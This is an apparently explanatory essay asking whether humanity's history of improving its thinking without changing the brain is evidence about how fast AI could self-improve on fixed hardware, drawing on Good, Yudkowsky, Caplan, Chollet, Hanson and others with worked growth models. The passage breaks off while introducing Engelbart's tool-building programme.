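# Human cognitive self-improvement without new hardware as evidence about AI takeoff

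## The question and the ideas it needs

Over several thousand years, people have found many ways to think better, including memory techniques, schooling, written numbers, algebra, libraries and universities, while their brains have hardly changed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that "essentially constant human brain architectures" produced all the technological progress in known history. Some biologists think that humans continued to evolve over the past ten thousand years, but on Yudkowsky's account nothing in that period came close to changing the brain's basic design.

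Developers, or an AI system itself, can similarly improve the system by writing better code, finding better training methods or organising the work differently while the chips stay the same. Such a gain is a software-only improvement. Can we learn anything from the human record about how far and how fast such improvements could advance AI?

The answer bears on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months or less and a slow one many years. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that the first such machine would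 be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good's argument covers every kind of improvement, including new chips. But new chips require factories, which take years to build. Yudkowsky's case for a very fast takeoff therefore relies on an AI making large gains with computing power it already has or can rent at short notice. If software-only improvement soon runs out, takeoff has to wait for the factories. People have never been able to enlarge their brains, so their history looks like a long trial of how much a mind can improve itself with the hardware it has.

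### What counts as fixed hardware

Renting more processors adds hardware, so it is not a software-only improvement. For people, it is harder to say what counts as adding hardware, and the system that stays fixed can reasonably be defined in three ways. The narrowest is the unaided mind, which is one brain without tools. A wider one is the mind with tools, which is one brain plus paper and similar aids. The widest is a society of fixed size, which is a constant number of brains working together.

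Long multiplication shows how much the choice matters. In *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2016), 48 adults, most of them students at a university in Taiwan, multiplied in their heads with no time limit. They got 92% of the answers right on problems such as 35 × 4. Accuracy fell to 86% with a three-digit number in place of the 35, to 73% with a four-digit number, and to 60% on problems such as 35 × 67. That last kind takes at least five steps. One must work out 35 × 7 = 245, remember the 245 while working out 35 × 60 = 2,100, and then add the two. The weakest third of the participants got only 40% of these problems right.

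Each of those steps is easy, but people lose track of the partial results. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) gives storing such results as one of the uses of the brain's small short-term stores, and people can store them on paper instead. Leiden University's *Improving maths in sixth graders* (2016) reported that Dutch pupils who wrote their calculations down were more likely to get the right answer. A thesis summary from IOPS (2016), a Dutch graduate school for psychometrics, reported that pupils got worse at problems like 56 × 23 over two decades, apparently in part because more of them had switched from written working to mental strategies. Pupils who choose to write may differ from pupils who do not, so the Dutch comparison alone cannot establish the size of the effect, but its direction fits the Taiwanese result.

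Suppose a student who gets 60% of problems right in her head learns the written method and then gets nearly all of them right. Has she improved without new hardware?

- If the boundary encloses the unaided mind, she has not. The paper is extra memory, and the gain disappears when someone takes it away.
- If it encloses the mind with tools, she has, provided that she owned paper all along and only the procedure is new. If the paper is new as well, part of her gain is a hardware purchase.
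- If it encloses a society of fixed size, the gain counts, and so does the larger gain when one person invents the procedure and everybody else copies it. A gain that comes from adding more people does not count.

Philosophers dispute whether a notebook can be part of a mind. The comparison with AI can leave that open, as long as the boundary of the system stays the same throughout the argument. An easy mistake is to treat the hardware as constant because the individual brain stayed the same, but then count the gains of a whole civilisation. The brain did stay the same while civilisation went from flint tools to spacecraft, but the number of brains and the stock of tools grew enormously over that time.

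It is not obvious which boundary corresponds to a fixed set of chips. A computer has memory it can write to, so it resembles the mind with tools. Developers can also change a model's scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it) without changing its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's behaviour. That is closer to giving a student a notebook and a procedure than to training her memory. If the chips run many copies of a model that divide the work, a society of fixed size may be the better match.

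### Returns, ceilings and the recursion factor

Returns are the amount of ability that a given amount of improvement effort buys. They can shrink quickly. Yudkowsky sketches a pessimistic view, the "intelligence fizzle", on which performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. Suppose that 1,000 units of work buy 3 units of ability and that it takes 10,000 units to buy 4. An AI that puts its 3 units back into the work now has 1,003 to invest, and these buy about 3.001. Reinvestment has gained it almost nothing. (Yudkowsky sets this view out in order to argue against it.)

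A ceiling is a level beyond which more effort of the same kind adds almost nothing. Returns can shrink without a ceiling. A logarithm, for example, rises without limit, but more and more slowly. Some ceilings are easy to see in advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have a lot of room to improve.

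Good's argument requires decent returns, but it also requires that one improvement help produce the next. The recursion factor, k, measures this by dividing the size of the next improvement by the size of the one that made it possible. Yudkowsky takes the letter from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through fission.

Let the first gain be g. It makes possible a second gain of kg, which makes possible a third of k²g, and so on:

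total = g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

Multiply both sides by k and subtract the result from the original line. Everything on the right cancels except g, so total × (1 − k) = g, and the total is g/(1 − k). This holds only while k is below 1 and stays constant. With a first gain of 10 points on some scale of ability, the running totals look like this:

| k | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the end |
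|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 65 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 500 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 21 | 159 | about 11,600 | no limit |

At k = 0.1, the follow-on gains add about a ninth to the original improvement, which hardly anyone would notice. At k = 0.9, they multiply it by ten. The process dies out in both cases because k is below 1, so "self-improvement fizzles" can describe a trivial outcome or a very large one. After two rounds, the totals for k = 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are 19, 20 and 21, so with any noise in the measurements, nobody could tell this early which process would die out and which would take off.

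*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a current counterpart of k, the recursive reproduction number R_AI, for the whole system that develops AI, including human researchers. R_AI divides the boost that better AI gives to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The boost excludes losses, such as those that occur when nobody can check the AI's results fast enough. When R_AI is above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, the effect fades.

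In the simplest version of this model, more researchers or more computing power can speed up progress without changing R_AI, because they scale the feedback and the damping equally. The speed of progress in a historical record therefore does not show whether the process feeds on itself. To find out, one has to estimate the feedback and the rising difficulty separately, over several cycles.

The value of k also does not determine how fast growth happens. The first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because the reaction needed a small share of neutrons that were released late to sustain itself. Yudkowsky notes that if the promptly released neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Burtsev finds a similar limit for AI. If R_AI is 2 and an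 improvement takes six months to produce a better research system, the effect of an extra improvement can double at most once every six months, however much effort goes in. The delay can be far longer for people, since a better way of teaching children improves research only once the children have grown up.

Whether improvement sustains itself also depends on where the boundary is drawn. In Burtsev's model, several laboratories can each have a value below 1 while the group as a whole has a value above 1, because an advance in one laboratory improves the tools in another and part of the benefit comes back. In an invented example, two identical laboratories each have an internal value of 0.6, and an advance in either passes on 0.5 to the other. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone, but the combined value is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so together their gains grow. Similarly, self-improvement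 might die out quickly in one person but continue in a community of people who read each other's work.

### Three regimes of growth

The sum g/(1 − k) gives the total gain from a single improvement and the further improvements it leads to. In real research, people keep working and producing new first gains. Economists describe this continuing process with an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If a 1% rise in rainfall raises a harvest by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

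Cunningham and colleagues apply this to algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability. A new method that gets the same result with half the computation doubles efficiency. They ask how the pace of new progress depends on the progress already made, holding outside inputs such as human labour and chips constant. Past discoveries can speed up new ones by serving as tools, but can also slow them down because the easy ones have already been made. The elasticity of new progress to past progress measures the net effect, which falls into one of three cases.

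If the elasticity is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as efficiency rises. At 0.5, for example, a fourfold rise in efficiency doubles new progress per year, since the square root of 4 is 2. But that progress adds to a base four times as large, so the growth rate halves. At exactly 1, new progress per year also rises fourfold, so the growth rate stays the same. Above 1, the growth rate rises; at 1.5, new progress per year rises eightfold on a fourfold base, so the growth rate doubles.

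Cunningham and colleagues label the fading case "fizzling out", but growth only slows and does not stop. At an elasticity of 0.5, efficiency eventually rises with the square of elapsed time, so it passes any given level after enough years. Efficiency would stop rising if it reached a ceiling, but an elasticity below 1 does not impose one.

When AI helps with the research, past progress affects new progress in two ways. One effect is direct, through the stock of known methods. The other is indirect, because better methods make the AI more capable, and a more capable AI finds more methods. The strength of the indirect effect is the product of the elasticities of its two steps, and the total is the sum of both effects. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the direct effect has an elasticity of 0.3, that 1% more efficiency gives 0.5% more capability, and that 1% more capability gives 0.8%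 more new progress. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so growth fades even though the AI is improving itself. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues find that present AI is below the threshold but moving towards it.

Good was too quick to conclude that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not follow if ideas get harder to find, or if some input that AI cannot supply limits the loop. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, makes the related point that even when a system gets better at improving systems, a larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation arrive sooner.

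The regimes also need not last. In Burtsev's model, R_AI can rise above 1 for a while and then fall as the available discoveries are used up, and Cunningham and colleagues expect similar "growth spurts" when AI speeds up some parts of the work and not others. Accelerating growth under a low ceiling would produce a short burst, while fading growth under a high ceiling would allow a very large improvement spread over decades. A fast takeoff needs a high ceiling, strong feedback, and development cycles short enough to fit several into a few months. The human record could be evidence about one of these and not the others.

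### When history is evidence

A fact about the past supports one forecast over another only if the two forecasts gave different odds of seeing it. If people who expect AI to stall and people who expect it to soar would both have predicted the history that humans had, we can't use that history to choose between their forecasts. Yudkowsky proposes that each side in such arguments should write its view down as a set of growth curves, state which historical observations those curves make likely or rule out, and only then revise its confidence in light of what happened.

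Bayes' rule gives how far the human record should shift belief between two rival hypotheses, "AI soon hits a ceiling" and "AI has much headroom". Suppose, purely for illustration, that the record has a probability of 0.9 if the ceiling hypothesis is true and 0.6 if the headroom hypothesis is true. The record then favours the ceiling hypothesis by 0.9 to 0.6, or 3 to 2. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would now give the ceiling hypothesis a 60% chance, and someone who started at 20% would go up to about 27%.

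That is a small shift for several thousand years of history, and it is small because of the 0.6. The ceiling hypothesis fits the record very well, but its rival fits tolerably too, so the record favors the ceiling hypothesis only weakly. If the 0.6 were 0.1, even odds would move to 90:10. Much of the disagreement over the human record is about this number. Someone who thinks that people were held back because they could never edit their own neurons will set it high, since on that view we should expect modest human gains whatever lies ahead for AI.

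Additional observations provide less evidence when they share a cause. Two independent observations, each favouring the ceiling by 3 to 2, would together move even odds to about 69:31. But if two trained skills level off, the same feature of the brain may explain both. Someone who already knew about the first would then hardly be surprised by the second, so the second should favour the ceiling by much less than 3 to 2.

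The probabilities also depend on which record one means, because the history of unaided minds and the history of whole societies could favour opposite hypotheses. If the long growth of human knowledge had a probability of 0.3 under the ceiling hypothesis and 0.6 under the headroom hypothesis, that observation alone would move even odds to 33:67 in favour of headroom. Yudkowsky lists a dozen or so growth records, from chess programs to scientific papers to hominid brains, and finds no single law in them. Some rise exponentially, while others need exponentially more input for each further step. Anyone who picks one of them as the model for AI has to defend the choice, and this is where the dispute begins over reference classes, the sets of past cases from which people forecast a new one.

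## The case that the record predicts slow self-improvement in AI

Some sceptics of fast takeoff argue that clever people have never managed to make themselves much cleverer. Others argue that civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. The first argument requires self-improvement to be very rare, but the second requires it to happen all the time.

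### Clever adults do not get cleverer

The economist Bryan Caplan made the case about individuals in a short post on Econlib (2013). He was reacting to a debate about superintelligence between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Caplan agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one came along, would do so gradually and in a decentralised way, but he was surprised that Hanson found the idea plausible in the first place. He reasoned roughly as follows:

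1. To find out whether intelligent beings raise their own intelligence, we should look at the ones that exist instead of imagining new ones.
2. Adults with high IQs typically do not get smarter over time, and neither do those who devote their lives to studying intelligence.
3. Self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off.
4. So there is little reason to expect an AI that makes itself smarter, and if one did, each gain would be smaller than the last.

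An IQ test measures the unaided mind, since test-takers can't use notes or a calculator. It also compares people with others their own age, so someone with a steady score may still be learning. A physicist may know far more at 50 than at 20 and have the same IQ at both ages. Steady scores are still some evidence that clever people can't use their intelligence to become more intelligent. If they could, their scores would rise over the years relative to their age group, and according to Caplan this doesn't happen.

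One reader, jsalvatier, objected in the comments under the post that people with high IQs have no powerful way to change how their brains work, while an AI with access to its own source code would. If that is right, Caplan's observation is only weak evidence about AI. Another reader, Romeo Stevens, denied the observation itself. He wrote that people have enhanced their own intelligence with pencil and paper, computers and well-run organisations, and that people who use these do get better at bringing about the futures they want.

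Jsalvatier accepts Caplan's boundary, the unaided mind, and Stevens widens it to include tools and organisations. Both can be right, but someone who counts paper and organisations as self-improvement can no longer dismiss history on the grounds that nobody had the means to improve. By that definition, people had the means and used them, so the slow pace of the results is evidence about AI.

Caplan's premise about levelling off is probably true, but it supports his conclusion much less than he needs. A process with a recursion factor of 0.9 also levels off, but at ten times the first gain. Carl, another reader, noted that human inventions often go far beyond their closest biological competitors before they reach any limit, and gave nuclear weapons and interplanetary spacecraft as examples. Jsalvatier thought that human intelligence left obvious room for improvement, such as thinking 100 times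 faster or having 100 times the working memory. Those examples are less helpful when the chips are fixed. To think 100 times faster on the same chips, an AI must do the same thinking with a hundredth of the computation, and the dispute is over whether software can improve that much.

Caplan also contrasts levelling off with growth that skyrockets to infinity, which leaves out the possibilities in between. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth that would reach infinity on a particular date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggested. It also identifies a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. A takeoff could therefore still happen within months even if infinite growth is ruled out.

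Caplan ultimately relies on the rule of thumb "I'll believe it when I see it." A reader named Luke asked whether Caplan would have applied it to the first atomic bomb. The rule fails whenever something happens for the first time, but most predictions of unprecedented events are wrong, so it is a reasonable starting point for someone who finds the detailed arguments on both sides weak.

In "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang asked what recursive self-improvement would look like in people. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang was examining the fear that programs will design better and better versions of themselves without end. De Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, reports and mostly accepts Chiang's answer that recursive self-improvement happens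 in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. On this view, Caplan was wrong to look for it in individuals. De Vries nevertheless rejects Chiang's conclusion about computers, because even if people could only improve through civilisation, a machine might have another route.

### Civilisation as the self-improving system

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, had developed the argument about civilisation at length in November 2017. His essay can be set out like this:

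1. Human problem-solving ability lies mostly in culture, tools and other people. A brain on its own achieves little, and children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence.
2. This larger system already improves itself, because better tools and knowledge help people to produce still better ones.
3. Its progress has been roughly linear. Bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions cancel the effect of the feedback.
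4. AI will become one more part of the same system.
5. So the system will go on improving at a roughly linear pace in the age of AI.

The system in this argument is a society that grew quickly, as Chollet (2012) himself stressed in *The Singularity is not coming*. By the estimates he used, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then rose about tenfold every 50 years. If progress was only linear while the number of brains grew that fast, progress in a society with a constant number of brains would presumably have slowed down. As evidence about fixed hardware, Chollet's history therefore supports a more pessimistic conclusion about self-improvement than the one he drew from it in 2017.

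Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He used the board game Go to dispute the idea that ability lies mostly in culture. Human masters learn from a vast stock of recorded games and from stronger players, and nobody could reinvent all of that alone and then beat professionals. The program AlphaGo also started from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with none, played against itself for three days and ended up far better than any person. So a single system could replace one large body of culture almost at once. Go is a favourable case, though, because the rules are exact and every game ends in a clear win or loss. Many questions in AI research have no such easy and reliable score. Yudkowsky expected this objection and asked why anyone should think the difference is sharp.

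Chollet had also argued that if brains were the limiting factor, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are nearly alike. No genius had a brain 100 times larger than normal, and none had much mental "software" that other people lack. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate could. The reply also applies to Caplan, who reasons from the same narrow range of human minds. It is strongest on software, because the differences among people who all run almost the same program are a poor guide to what a different program could do on similar hardware.

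Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree less about bottlenecks than they seem to. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who could do no new physics or biology experiments, and he guessed that AI research might then go 50 times faster. That guess assumes bottlenecks remove 95% of the speed-up, but it still means 50 years of research would take one year. Chollet's argument shows that bottlenecks would waste part of any improvement in the researchers. To conclude that progress would be slow, he would also have to show that they waste nearly all of it.

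Yudkowsky's other example is Kasparov versus the World, a single chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this to show that human brains combine poorly because speech passes so little information between them. If so, the history of societies understates what the same amount of thinking could achieve with better communication. But one game is weak evidence, and chess may be unusually hard to divide among many players.

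### Was the progress linear?

Chollet's argument depends on the claim that progress has been linear. Yudkowsky called this an odd thing to say about the past 10,000 years, pointing to the exponential growth of world GDP. But he broadly agreed that science has not accelerated in recent decades, which he blamed on bureaucracy. GDP is also a poor test of self-improvement, because it rises with population even if nobody has learned anything. It measures output, while Chollet's claim is about the growth of understanding.

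Some writers share Chollet's picture of civilisation as the self-improving system but not his forecast of linear progress. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, liked the idea of civilisation as an outer layer of the brain but held that its progress had already become exponential. Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, suggests that superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years in which people have had writing. (Most historians date the first writing to a little over 5,000 years ago.) She uses this to play down the idea of a sudden launch, but she describes the population growth she attributes to it as "exponential-upon-exponential".

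Evidence from computing gives Chollet some support. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper against the singularity hypothesis cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found in 2022 that exponential improvements in hardware led to only linear gains. But for scientific progress as a whole, Chollet's 2012 essay relied on a general impression. He wrote that physics did not advance 50 times as far between 1940 and 1990 as in the previous 50 years, and may have advanced slightly less. Most people would agree, but "as far" has no unit, and whether progress looks linear depends on the unit. For example, a quantity that doubles every decade grows linearly if one counts the doublings.

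Chollet also built a small model to explain why growing effort might yield linear progress. In the model, a new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact between 0 and 100 and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 units of effort each and choose the remaining discoveries that give the most impact for that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that discovery gets exponentially harder, so exponentially growing resources are just enough to keep progress linear.

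His numbers do not fit that description. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact, and since 310 is 39% of 801, the third researcher would manage only about 120. The decline from 310 to 246 is much gentler, and simple reasoning explains why. Suppose researchers have taken every discovery whose impact is more than λ times its effort. If λ then falls by half, say from 4 to 2, twice as many discoveries qualify and the typical one needs twice as much effort. Their combined impact doubles while the combined effort quadruples. Total impact therefore rises with the square root of total effort:

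total impact after n researchers ≈ 816 × √n

This gives 816, 338 and 259 for the first three researchers, close to Chollet's results. The rule holds for roughly the first third of the effort the field can absorb. After that, the impact of each additional researcher falls linearly until nothing remains to discover.

With square-root returns, the model implies that if scientific effort grows tenfold every 50 years, total impact grows by a factor of about 3.2 over the same period, which is slower than the effort but still exponential. Progress in a single field stops when the field runs out of discoveries, but the model doesn't produce a long period of linear progress while effort grows exponentially. The claim that science has progressed linearly under such growth therefore has to rest on the historical impression alone.

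In Chollet's second model, an AI does research on AI, and its speed is proportional to the total impact of its discoveries so far. Each discovery has a fixed fraction of the previous one's impact, so the total approaches a ceiling, the AI stops getting faster, and its progress dwindles towards zero unless its computing resources grow exponentially. Chollet conceded that progress could look exponential at first if many large discoveries were available. He meant this as a minor qualification, but it may matter most for how long a takeoff lasts, since a fast takeoff needs only a short burst of rapid progress.

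If square-root returns replaced the fixed fraction, an AI with constant hardware would improve at a constant rate until the discoveries ran out. When its total impact had quadrupled, for example, it would work four times as fast, but each unit of effort would yield a quarter as much, so the two effects would cancel. This linear progress matches Chollet's 2017 forecast better than his own model does. If returns were even slightly better than the square root, progress would accelerate.

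Chollet has not withdrawn the argument, although he seems to have softened it. Yudkowsky cited the 2017 essay as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but the title in Chollet's list of essays now has "Implausibility" instead. In the summary there, Chollet still attributes the whole idea to "a profound misunderstanding" of intelligence. In a note added to the 2012 essay, he cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as data for the claim that science yields less per unit of effort.

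### Intelligence and the ability that tools give

Much of the disagreement so far comes from using "intelligence" to mean two things. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, use the word only for an individual's cognitive capacity. They use "techne" for the broader ability to solve problems, including with the help of technology. A student who learns long multiplication on paper gains techne, but her intelligence stays the same. Applied to fixed hardware, this distinction separates the unaided mind from the mind with tools.

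The argument starts from two facts about people. Intelligence has changed little over recorded history while techne has improved enormously, and techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. If machines overtake human techne, the argument concludes, the transition will probably be prolonged rather than explosive, because machines take longer to cross a wider range of human ability. A machine improving by 10 points a year would need six months to cross a range of 5 points, but ten years to cross a range of 100.

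How long an AI takes to cross the band depends on its speed as well as the band's width, and that speed might increase as the AI improves. An AI may also acquire techne more easily than a person, because much of it is written knowledge and software that people spend years learning to use and an AI can take in or run directly. Yudkowsky made a similar point against Chollet, arguing that if human ability lies mostly in external tools, we still can't infer how fast a machine would improve with its tools on board and a fast connection to them.

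In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding makes a related distinction between cognitive abilities and the ability to achieve goals. He regards the brain as one tool among many, necessary for almost everything people do but never sufficient. People have always used their latest tools to build new ones, so machines that help build better machines would continue a familiar process. Even a million times as many agents working on software would soon run into other limits, such as energy and hardware production. Vinding therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question of whether the economy can grow explosively.

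His best example comes from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip maker Intel as a superintelligence that improves itself. Intel's engineers design chips on computers, and the new chips make those computers faster, which helps with the next design. Yet Naam observed that Intel's growth, like Google's, was slowing in percentage terms.

Intel had a real feedback loop and did not explode, so a loop alone is not enough to produce explosive growth. But Naam's growth figures, which for Google are revenue, employees and servers, do not measure how good a company is at designing things. They also cover years in which Intel and Google kept adding people and machines, so they are weak evidence of what either could have done with a fixed stock of both. Vinding's limits on energy and hardware production apply to an expanding economy. They would hold back an AI that needs more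 chips, but they do not show how much its software could improve on the chips it has.

Neither Vinding nor Naam has changed his mind. Vinding's book first appeared in 2016, and the 2024 edition cites his later work on slowing economic growth in support. Naam argued again in a September 2026 guest post that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) mentions that post.

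### Many small innovations in one economy

Hanson expects much faster growth than the other sceptics do, but he rejects a "local" explosion, in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources overtakes everyone else within weeks. In a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he began from the premise that intelligence is just the average of a mind's ability at many mental tasks. A mind performs these tasks with many separate modules, so improving it overall means improving many of them. Innovators usually sell or share what they find, and the rest of the world is already trying to innovate as well as it can. To overtake everyone else, a small project would need better versions of perhaps thousands of modules, which Hanson thought was far too much for it to achieve.

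Hanson compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself, but industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that gives 15 reasons for doubting a local explosion. One is that humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may have required only a small difference in brains.

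Hanson draws his lesson from the whole world economy, where people, tools and computers all multiply, so it fits none of the boundaries for fixed hardware. But one of his premises is that hardware advances drive most software innovation, because good ideas usually already exist and have to wait until computers are cheap enough to run them. If so, software progress would soon stall once chips stopped improving.

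A reader of the 2014 post objected that some of the largest improvements needed no new equipment. In the nineteenth century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that doctors were killing patients by not washing their hands. Soap and water already existed, and deaths fell as soon as the doctors in his clinic changed their habits. This is one of the clearest software-only improvements in history. It also illustrates Hanson's view of how such improvements spread, since most of the medical profession rejected the finding during Semmelweis's lifetime.

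Hanson's argument about single projects does not show that takeoff as a whole will be slow. He grants that better software may help people write still better software, but says this gives no project an advantage if outsiders benefit almost as much. That is a reason to expect many winners, but the entire field could still speed up together, as Burtsev's two laboratories do when each benefits from the other's advances.

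Hanson, an economist whom people often cite against fast takeoff, forecasts explosive growth with a gradual and widely shared approach to it. In *AI risk again*, a March 2023 restatement of his views on Overcoming Bias, he extrapolated from earlier changes in human economic growth, a method forecasters call the outside view. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, or grows by a little under 5% a year. Hanson expected a transition of roughly a decade, most likely to an economy dominated by AI, after which the economy might double every few months. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year.

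Hanson had not changed his main conclusion by 2023, but his timelines now look too long. In 2014 he thought that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he places AI at least a century away. His 2023 restatement still put the transition in the next few centuries. He added that systems like ChatGPT could not even try to improve themselves rapidly without great skill at designing and testing new architectures. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that developers increasingly use AI in AI research, so that obstacle now looks smaller.

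In a more cautious forecast, the economist Charles Jones accepts that AI capabilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to do so, but expects them to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). If he is right, AI could far exceed human ability while the economy's growth rate barely changes, and a long record of steady economic growth would be a poor guide to how fast AI itself can improve.

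## The case that the record does not carry over, because nobody could rewrite the brain

Caplan reasoned from clever adults and Chollet from civilisation as a whole, but both assumed that the way minds have improved so far is a guide to how an AI would improve. In 2008, Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt this. Writing, mathematics and the scientific method changed what people think about and the tools they think with, but not the brain itself. If an AI could redesign the part of itself that thinks, a forecast based on human history would leave out the most important feedback.

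### The protected interpreter

Yudkowsky made the argument in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2008 essay about what he calls optimisation processes, which find the rare arrangements that serve some purpose. Engineers, for example, can reliably assemble car parts into a working vehicle, which random shuffling would almost never produce. Natural selection is another such process. Most of its products, such as cats, do not change how it works. One of the few exceptions is sexual reproduction, which let selection combine genes from two parents.

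Yudkowsky argues that in human history the brain has been in the position of natural selection. He calls it a "protected interpreter." In programming, an interpreter is a program that reads other programs and carries out their instructions. People can write better and better programs for it, and use some of them to write others, but the interpreter stays the same. Yudkowsky claims that the brain's way of learning has likewise not changed, though he doesn't deny that all learning changes the connections between neurons.

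In a later post, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky divides the work of a mind into five levels. A change at one level affects all the levels below it.

| Level | In people | Have people redesigned it? |
|---|---|---|
| What designs the mind | Natural selection | No |
| How the mind works | The brain's methods of learning, remembering and reasoning | No |
| Knowledge about thinking | The practice of science | Yes |
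| Ordinary knowledge | How gravity works, how much weight steel can bear | Yes |
| Particular problems | Building a bridge | Yes |

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories, which looks like an ordinary programming problem from the bottom row. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, the AI can install the new one in itself, so solving the problem changes how its mind works. No human inventor has been able to change their own brain this way. Yudkowsky notes that the first person to discover Bayes' theorem still had a brain that didn't reason by it.

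By the same standard, an AI that only learns through a fixed training method still has a protected interpreter, even though its weights keep changing. The protection ends when it can improve the training method or its own basic design.

Yudkowsky concludes that people who extend the curve of human progress into the age of AI are "drawing the wrong graph" because they plot results against time. He would instead plot results against the amount of thinking that produced them, since that relation might still hold if the thinker changes.

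In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky imagines that computer chips double in speed every 18 months while human engineers design them, and that programs running on the chips then replace the engineers. The first doubling after the switch takes 18 months. The programs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months. He uses the example to show that the 18-month doubling time depended on engineers who thought at a constant speed, and doesn't offer it as a forecast.

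New chips are not a software-only improvement, but the same sum applies if better software lets an AI do its research with half the computation. What the sum leaves out is that research gets harder. Let each doubling require *a* times as much research as the one before. Since the researchers are also twice as fast each time, the time per doubling changes by a factor of *a*/2:

total time = 18 × (1 + a/2 + (a/2)² + …) = 18/(1 − a/2) months

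With *a* = 1, the total is the original 36 months, and with *a* = 1.5 it is 72. At *a* = 2, every doubling takes 18 months, and above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

History can help estimate *a*. According to Yudkowsky, Intel's research effort grew exponentially but doubled more slowly than the power of its chips. So each doubling of chip power needed less than twice as much research as the one before, and *a* was below 2. That record would point to acceleration if research needed only thinking, but research also needs factories and experiments, and *a* could be quite different for AI software. Still, the example shows that Yudkowsky can use the human record to learn how fast problems get harder, provided he also knows how much effort people put in.

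Yudkowsky is less careful when he answers the worry that an AI might need exponentially more work for each further improvement. He replies that natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, did not need exponentially more time for each improvement in the brains of human ancestors. But those brains also grew, so this is not a record of improvement on fixed hardware. He says human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, though he thinks better design explains most of the difference in ability.

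The argument also doesn't imply that a self-modifying AI must take off. Yudkowsky says that a weak one would achieve nothing, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Even if he is entirely right about the protected interpreter, that would only make the human record more probable under the headroom hypothesis, raising the 0.6 in the earlier example towards 0.9. The record would then favour neither the ceiling hypothesis nor the headroom hypothesis.

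### Why Engelbart's tools did not run away

One well-documented group did try to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed a research programme to improve people's ability to understand and solve complex problems, mainly by giving them computers. At the time, most people who used computers used them for calculation. Engelbart wanted a person to write, plan and argue at a screen while the machine kept track of how the ideas fitted together.

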